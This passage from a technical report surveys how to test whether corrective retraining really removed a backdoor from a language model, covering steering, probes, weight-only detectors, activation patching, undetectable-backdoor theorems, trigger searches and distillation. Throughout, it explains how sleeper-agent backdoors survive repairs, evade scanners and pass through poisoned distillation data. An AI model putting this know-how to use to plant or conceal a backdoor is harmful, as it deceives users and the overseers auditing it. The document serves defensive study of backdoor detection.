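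In the Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the trigger shifted activity at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations. After NEEDLE, triggered and untriggered prompts were at the same position along *b*. A retrained model that still showed a shift of 20 standard deviations would evidently be detecting the trigger.

The second half tests whether the signal still has an effect. The tester adds the direction *b* to the repaired model's activity on prompts without the trigger, a technique called steering, and counts how often the planted behaviour appears.

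The two repairs from the first section show why the tester should try several strengths. Let *s* be the strength, where 1 is the shift that the trigger itself caused before the repair. On prompts like the retraining data, the log-odds of the planted reply after repair A are −6 at any strength, because the weight on the signal is zero. After repair B, they are 12*s* − 6 − 12 = 12*s* − 18.

| Strength of the added signal | Planted reply after repair A | Planted reply after repair B |
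|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At strength 1 the repairs look the same. A stronger signal overcomes what repair B added and exposes the link it left in place.

Real models respond in more complicated ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Steering strongly along *b* might therefore produce the planted behaviour in a clean model too, so the result is evidence of a backdoor only if the clean model needs much stronger steering.

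As a comparison, the tester should also change the repaired model's activity by the same amount in random directions. When Kim and colleagues deleted the four refusal directions from Gemma's activity, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 95.3% to 18.0%. Deleting equally large random parts of the activity lowered that share to between 56.3% and 81.3%. Without this comparison, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to the refusal directions.

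### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, often by measuring how far that activity lies along one direction. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built such probes for their backdoored models without using the trigger. They found the directions by comparing a model's activity on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probes almost perfectly separated prompts on which a model was about to misbehave from other prompts.

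This raised the hope that the same direction could switch a backdoor off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering the models along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, which fits the NEEDLE results.

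The two findings are compatible, because detecting a state and controlling it are different tasks. Suppose the trigger changes two internal signals, *u* and *v*, from 0 to 1, and the log-odds of the planted action are 12*v* − 6. A probe that reads *u* identifies every triggered prompt. But on those prompts, the action still appears 99.8% of the time after *u* is set back to 0, while setting *v* to 0 reduces that to 0.2%.

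In the same example, if retraining repairs the model by reducing the weight on *v* to zero, the action stops permanently. But *u* still changes whenever the trigger appears, so the probe still detects triggered prompts. If the probe stops working, the backdoor may still be there, because retraining may have altered *u* and left *v* intact.

Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Steering that seems to switch off a backdoor may only have left the model unable to write the planted text, so a tester should also read the model's ordinary answers.

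Steering can also start from the planted action instead of the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for directions that make a model take a known backdoored action, then tried to infer the trigger's meaning from each direction. This worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights without a reference model

Probes and activity comparisons show a backdoor's effects only on inputs that trigger it or are close to those that do. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no substitute dataset, however large and varied, will reliably contain such inputs. But the weights are the same whatever the input.

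In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find a backdoor from the weights alone. They made their backdoors by directly editing fewer than ten neurons, without training the model as a whole. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones, and gave the auditor no clean version to compare with.

The researchers first asked two AI models to inspect each checkpoint for up to two hours. They then built an automatic detector from five measurements of the last MLP layer, such as whether one neuron has unusually large weights or pushes the output unusually strongly towards a single word. Two of the measurements came from AI analysis of the checkpoints, and the other three from the researchers' knowledge of how the edit works.

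| Method | Edited checkpoints it flagged | Clean checkpoints it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Inspection by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Detector, two measurements from AI analysis | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Detector, three measurements from the edit's design | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Detector, all five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra reached no verdict on the other 99% of clean checkpoints, so it never cleared one. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints but also 41% of the edited ones. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as detectable by frontier AI agents. These agents can detect many of the edits, but a clean verdict from one of them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

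The detector was tested on only 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints. It caught 32 of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of the clean ones, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three models, and versions of the same three appeared in the detector's training data.

Even if the 9.7% false-alarm rate is accurate, it is a problem when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 published checkpoints had such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of them and about 960 clean ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

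### Why the detector may miss trained backdoors

The detector looks for a few neurons with extreme weights in one layer, but a backdoor learned in training may not have any. Zeng and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their edit changes a few weight vectors a lot. Li and Kim's trained backdoor survived until they had undone its changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks, so a backdoor of that kind can work without any unusual neurons in the last layer.

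Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own family of edits, and they call for tests on others. Until someone runs it on trained backdoors, a pass is almost no evidence that corrective retraining worked.

Scanners for trained backdoors rely on different signs. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use two: backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and their attention and output probabilities show distinctive patterns when the trigger is present. A repair might change those signs without removing the backdoor, so a defender should first test a scanner on repaired models whose backdoors are known to have survived.

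Comparing weights doesn't solve the problem either. A defender can subtract the suspect model's weights before the repair from its weights afterward, but the difference shows only what the retraining changed. Isolating the attacker's change requires a copy of the model from before the backdoor was inserted.

### Harmless traces and missing ones

A trace can be real and still have no effect on behaviour. In the repaired agent that Huang and colleagues examined, words related to the trigger were still prominent in some middle layers even though the agent did its ordinary task. In the Gemma model with the insult backdoor, NEEDLE returned triggered prompts to normal along the backdoor direction, but they stayed slightly higher than untriggered ones along the refusal directions. Either trace could be part of a dormant backdoor or just the way the model now represents an odd word.

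A trace can also be missing because the tester measured the wrong part of the activity. Kim and colleagues calculated the direction for the insult backdoor at different positions in the text, then applied the simplest edit each time:

| Where they measured the activity | Attack success rate after the edit, Gemma | Attack success rate after the edit, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9.0% |
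| First token of the reply | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| All tokens of the reply | 5.5% | 2.5% |

In Gemma, the procedure found a usable direction for the backdoor in the reply but not at the end of the prompt, so a tester who looked only there would have concluded that the backdoor had none. The best single position also differed between the two models, so a position that works on one can fail on the other.

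Some backdoors are built to avoid leaving the usual traces. The online post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes test models trained so that their internal activity on triggered prompts matches a clean model's. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some of the methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

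### Interventions that can settle the question

To find out whether a trace matters, the tester has to change it and watch the output. One way is to copy activity between the backdoored and repaired models. Both read the same triggered prompt, and partway through the calculation the tester replaces one model's activity at a chosen layer with the other's. The two directions of copying answer different questions:

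- Copying from the backdoored model into the repaired one tests the later layers. If the planted behaviour appears, the repaired model can still turn the trigger's signal into that behaviour.
- Copying from the repaired model into the backdoored one tests the earlier layers. If the planted behaviour appears, the repaired model still registers the trigger in a form that a backdoor can use.

The first test needs a clean model as a control. Activity near the end of the network already largely determines the next word, so copying it from the backdoored model would make almost any model produce the planted reply. If copying an earlier layer produces the behaviour in the repaired model but not in the clean one, the result points to a surviving backdoor. The clean model should come from the same original weights as the backdoored one, because separately trained models represent the same information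 in different ways, and activity copied between them would carry little of that information across.

The second test has a similar weakness with meaningful triggers. A clean model also represents the word "Reykjavik", and the resulting activity might be enough to set off the backdoored model's later layers. If it is, the same result from the repaired model isn't evidence that the backdoor remains.

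If a tester restores the old weights in some layers and the planted behaviour returns, this doesn't show that retraining only hid the backdoor. The old weights contain the backdoor, so the behaviour would also return after a true removal. The intervention has to supply only the trigger's signal and leave the repaired weights unchanged.

A positive result from the first test, with its control, is strong evidence that retraining only suppressed the backdoor. A negative result applies only to the layers, positions and strengths that the tester tried. All of these interventions need either the trigger or a direction calculated from it.

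## What can be claimed when the trigger is unknown

Most of the tests described so far require knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can test the repaired network on ordinary inputs, search the network for the trigger, or try the repair on backdoors they planted themselves. Each method supports a narrower claim than "the backdoor is gone". For some backdoors, there is a proof that no practical test could establish that claim.

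### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a network misbehaves on a share *p* of prompts of some kind. The chance that *n* random prompts of that kind show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 prompts without a failure, *p* is 0.99%. The tester can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1%, but only on prompts like those in the test. If such prompts never contain the trigger, the result doesn't show how the network behaves when the trigger appears.

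Rare triggers cause nearly the same problem. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor always works, a test of 300 random prompts will miss it 97% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts. If the trigger is a long random string, no feasible number of random prompts would turn it up.

An attacker also doesn't have to wait for the trigger to occur by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks its accuracy on a sample of applications. The seller then charges applicants for advice on changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan. The bank's estimate of average accuracy can be correct even though the classifier approves every applicant who follows this advice.

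### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The same paper proves that, for some backdoors, a better test wouldn't help. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish networks that contain it from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. There are two main versions of the definition, depending on what the tester can see:

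- **Black-box undetectability.** The tester can only give the network inputs and read its outputs.
- **White-box undetectability.** The tester also has every weight.

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoored network checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. A tester without the key can't find any input on which this network differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the signature check, but still can't produce an input that passes it.

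The white-box theorem covers a much narrower kind of network, called random Fourier features. Such a network classifies an input *x* by the sign of a weighted sum:

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

*gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer can draw the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but hides a pattern, so that a small secret change to the input reverses the network's answer. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so an auditor can't find the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. The paper proves a similar result, under a different assumption, for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which are more common.

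These theorems also limit what anyone can claim after a repair. A test that reliably distinguished clean networks from backdoored ones would be a detector, and the theorems rule out efficient detectors for the backdoors they cover.

Another theorem shows that any network can be rebuilt, with a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights. Retraining by gradient descent can't remove a backdoor from such a network, but a defender would notice the problem because the network can't learn anything else either.

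The signature backdoor is a more realistic concern. On inputs without a valid signature, the part of the network that checks signatures doesn't affect the output, so in common designs its weights receive no gradient, while the rest of the network can still learn normally. The paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor, one that can't be detected even by inspecting the weights, can also survive gradient descent.

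### The assumptions in December 2026

Several results from late 2026 come close to the assumptions behind these theorems, but none overturns them.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time for *n* variables as about 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That is far slower than polynomial, so one-way functions can still exist.

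In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't identify the affected systems. Even if the weaknesses broke one one-way function, the black-box theorem would still apply as long as another exists.

The Fourier-features theorem assumes that quantum computers can't solve at least one of two lattice problems in polynomial time: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, or finding a full set of short independent vectors. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that takes about *n* to the power of log *n* steps. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream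 cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices.

The theorem concerns lattices in general, so an attack on structured ones doesn't refute it. The attack might apply to more lattices than the panel's summary suggests, since the paper's title, as Aaronson (2026) gives it in *Now It Can Be Told*, also mentions "integral lattices". Even if the attack worked on every lattice, it wouldn't formally refute the theorem's assumption, because *n* to the power of log *n* grows faster than any polynomial. The backdoor would, however, be much less secure than its designers hoped.

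The ReLU result assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Researchers have linked its difficulty to that of finding a small group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the graph. All these assumptions remain unproved, as they were in 2022.

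### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The theorems cover attackers who add a signature check to the network or control the random numbers used in its training. Most backdoors discussed so far came from training on poisoned examples, which gives the attacker less control. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think poisoned data would probably leave detectable statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. Let *V* be the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered, and suppose the network needs *m* examples to learn it. A defender with *m* similar examples, each labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training and obtain a network that follows *V* about as accurately. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the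 defender to learn in this way.

Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the proof. The attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result helps a defender who already has triggered examples, perhaps from the records of an incident. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide those examples. The result is only about reconstructing the rule, so it leaves open whether a defender can detect or remove a backdoor.

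### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate (x + u) + (y − u). All three operations are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). After many repetitions with different values of *u*, the most common answer is therefore almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

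A similar method works on a backdoored network if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Say the correct answer is 2x + 1, but the attacker has made the network answer 50 when *x* is 0. The defender asks about 3 and 6 instead, gets 7 and 13, and extends the line back to 0, which gives the correct answer, 1. When inputs have many dimensions, the defender chooses two random points that lie on a line with the input, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

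The paper proves that backdoors can be removed in this way for three classes of function:

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few inputs | A complete clean model | Inputs must be uniformly random |
| A linear function of *n* numbers | One clean answer at a time | Small errors can grow in proportion to *n* |
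| A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* numbers | One clean answer at a time | Small errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of simple patterns that each have a substantial weight. The defender queries the suspect model to list these patterns. A backdoor that affects few inputs can't change the list. The defender then estimates the weights from fresh, trusted data, so only the list carries over from the suspect model to the new one.

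The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a sample. The method is limited by a second assumption, that the correct answers belong to one of these classes. Nobody has shown this for the correct labels of photographs, let alone for good replies to prompts. The proofs don't cover corrective retraining, because the methods in the last two rows leave the suspect network unchanged and correct its answers from outside.

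### Searching for the trigger

If a search recovers the trigger, the defender can use exact purification and all the tests that need the trigger. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for triggers in image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put almost any image in that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target.

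The method needs some clean images and assumes a fairly small, fixed trigger and a manageable number of classes. It found the backdoors in both full-precision networks in *Quantization Blindspots*, but two networks are too few to estimate a success rate.

A language model has no short list of classes, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens. Search methods therefore make assumptions about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

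*TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to find backdoors in LoRA adapters for image generators. The scan can find even triggers of several tokens, because most fragments of the trigger and many similar tokens also set off the behaviour. A backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase would be harder to find this way. In the sleeper-agent experiments, training on near-miss prompts taught models to respond only to the exact tag, so attempting a repair this way could make a later scan less effective.

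Other searches start from the output. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) looks for the words that make a model's answers most harmful. This search could easily miss a backdoor that makes the model switch languages or refuse ordinary requests, because those answers aren't obviously harmful.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes searching for a trigger and an output at the same time, with lengths of 10 and 20 tokens. The score is the share of ordinary prompts on which the reconstructed trigger produces the reconstructed output. Specially chosen strings can force unwanted answers from clean models too, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The tester should run the same search on clean models and compare the scores.

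Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assumes neither a particular trigger nor a particular output. It searches for memorised poisoned examples in three steps:

1. Have the suspect model generate text, in the hope that it repeats some of those examples.
2. Pick out strings that keep recurring.
3. Rank these strings by how they affect the model's attention and output probabilities.

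*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code. According to the paper, the scanner is suited mainly to fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), another group tested the first step on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The result shows that a model's freely generated text can contain almost no evidence of its backdoor. It doesn't show that the scanner fails on fixed strings, the triggers it suits best, because the trigger here is a theme.

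A scan is most useful before the repair, because the defender can use any trigger it finds to test the repaired model. If the scan finds nothing before or after the repair, the second result adds little evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the scan may be unable to find this kind of backdoor.

### Planted backdoors as a control

A defender can't measure what a repair did to an unknown backdoor, but can measure what it does to known ones. Unlike dummy backdoors used as a treatment, these controls must play no part in the repair:

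1. Choose backdoors with different kinds of trigger and planted behaviour. Ideally, someone other than the person doing the repair makes the choice.
2. Plant each one in a separate copy of the suspect model, and check that it works.
3. Run the same repair on every copy and on the suspect model itself. Keep the planted triggers and behaviours out of the retraining examples, and decide in advance when to stop.
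4. Test each planted backdoor with its trigger, including in new contexts, in a relearning test, and after further fine-tuning and quantisation.
5. Count a backdoor as removed only if it passes all these tests.

The defender needs to plant the backdoors in separate copies of the suspect model because removing one backdoor often removes others in the same model. This also gives the defender a reference they would otherwise lack, since the suspect model itself never had the planted backdoors. After the same repair, it shows how a model without those backdoors responds to their triggers and how fast it learns the backdoors.

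If the repair removes a share *r* of all backdoors of these kinds, the chance that it removes 15 out of 15 is r¹⁵. Setting this to 5% gives r = 0.05^(1/15), or about 82%. The defender can claim, with 95% confidence, that the repair removes at least 82% of such backdoors.

| Backdoors planted | Lower bound if all are removed | Lower bound if all but one are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
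| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 15 | 82% | 72% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |

Raising the bound to 95% requires testing 59 planted backdoors without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the backdoors are independent samples from one population. If 15 backdoors all use an unusual word to trigger insults, testing them is closer to repeating one test, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent samples would.

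The bound applies to the attacker's backdoor only if it resembles the ones the defender planted. The attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove, for instance if the attacker planted it during the model's original training and the defender added the others to a finished model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that durability also depended on the optimiser and on how the researchers had made the poisoned data, so the defender should vary these too. The defender should also include at least one backdoor that needs two conditions at once, like the triggers in the TrojAI tests that combined one phrase in the system prompt with another in the user's message.

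A justified claim might read: "The repair removed all 15 planted backdoors, which used words, styles and locations as triggers. We found no sign of another backdoor, but did not test for other kinds of triggers." This is much weaker than claiming the model is clean, but another tester could check it.

### Training a fresh network instead

The defender can also discard the suspect weights and use distillation, which trains a new network, the student, on the suspect model's filtered answers. If the student starts from random or trusted weights, it can't inherit a suppressed backdoor directly, so a backdoor can reach it only through the training examples. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) used an early version of this method for image classifiers, but its student kept some of the suspect network's knowledge from the start, which weakens this argument.

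*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied the idea to models already trained to forget something, such as Korean. The researchers distilled these models into randomly initialised students, then compared how quickly the originals, the students and models trained on filtered data relearned what they were meant to forget. Distillation made the forgetting more durable. This is encouraging for backdoor removal, because relearning often exposes repairs that only suppressed the backdoor. However, each student needed as many training steps as the original model's pretraining.

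Tests on backdoors also suggest that most don't pass through clean data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), the backdoored teachers had attack success rates of about 20%, while students trained on their answers to ordinary prompts stayed below 6%. The students also showed the planted behaviour on 1% to 4% of prompts without a trigger, so some of their measured attack success was probably unrelated to the backdoor. However, a backdoor this weak in the teacher is fairly easy to keep out of the student.

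The student should learn only from the suspect model's written answers, not from its output probabilities. The probabilities contain far more information and can transfer a backdoor to the student even if none of the examples show it.

Whether a student ends up with a backdoor depends on the prompts as much as on the teacher. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) explains that distillation erases artificial triggers because they never appear in clean data, but a trigger that occurs naturally in that data can pass to the student. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, produced strongly backdoored students even from a clean teacher by poisoning the images used for distillation.

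Filtering has to catch these examples, and spot checks won't be enough. Suppose the defender collects a million answers and the trigger, an ordinary word, appears in 250 of the prompts. Souly and colleagues needed that many poisoned documents to backdoor models of every size they tested. A reviewer who reads 300 of the answers at random has about a 93% chance of missing all 250. An automatic filter can check every answer, but it has to recognise the planted behaviour, which is hard if it is a subtle flaw in code.

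The planted-backdoor test works here too. The defender plants known backdoors in copies of the teacher, distils each copy through the same filter, and tests the students. With large models, even one distillation may take too much compute, so the defender would have to run the test on smaller models and assume that the results also hold for larger ones.
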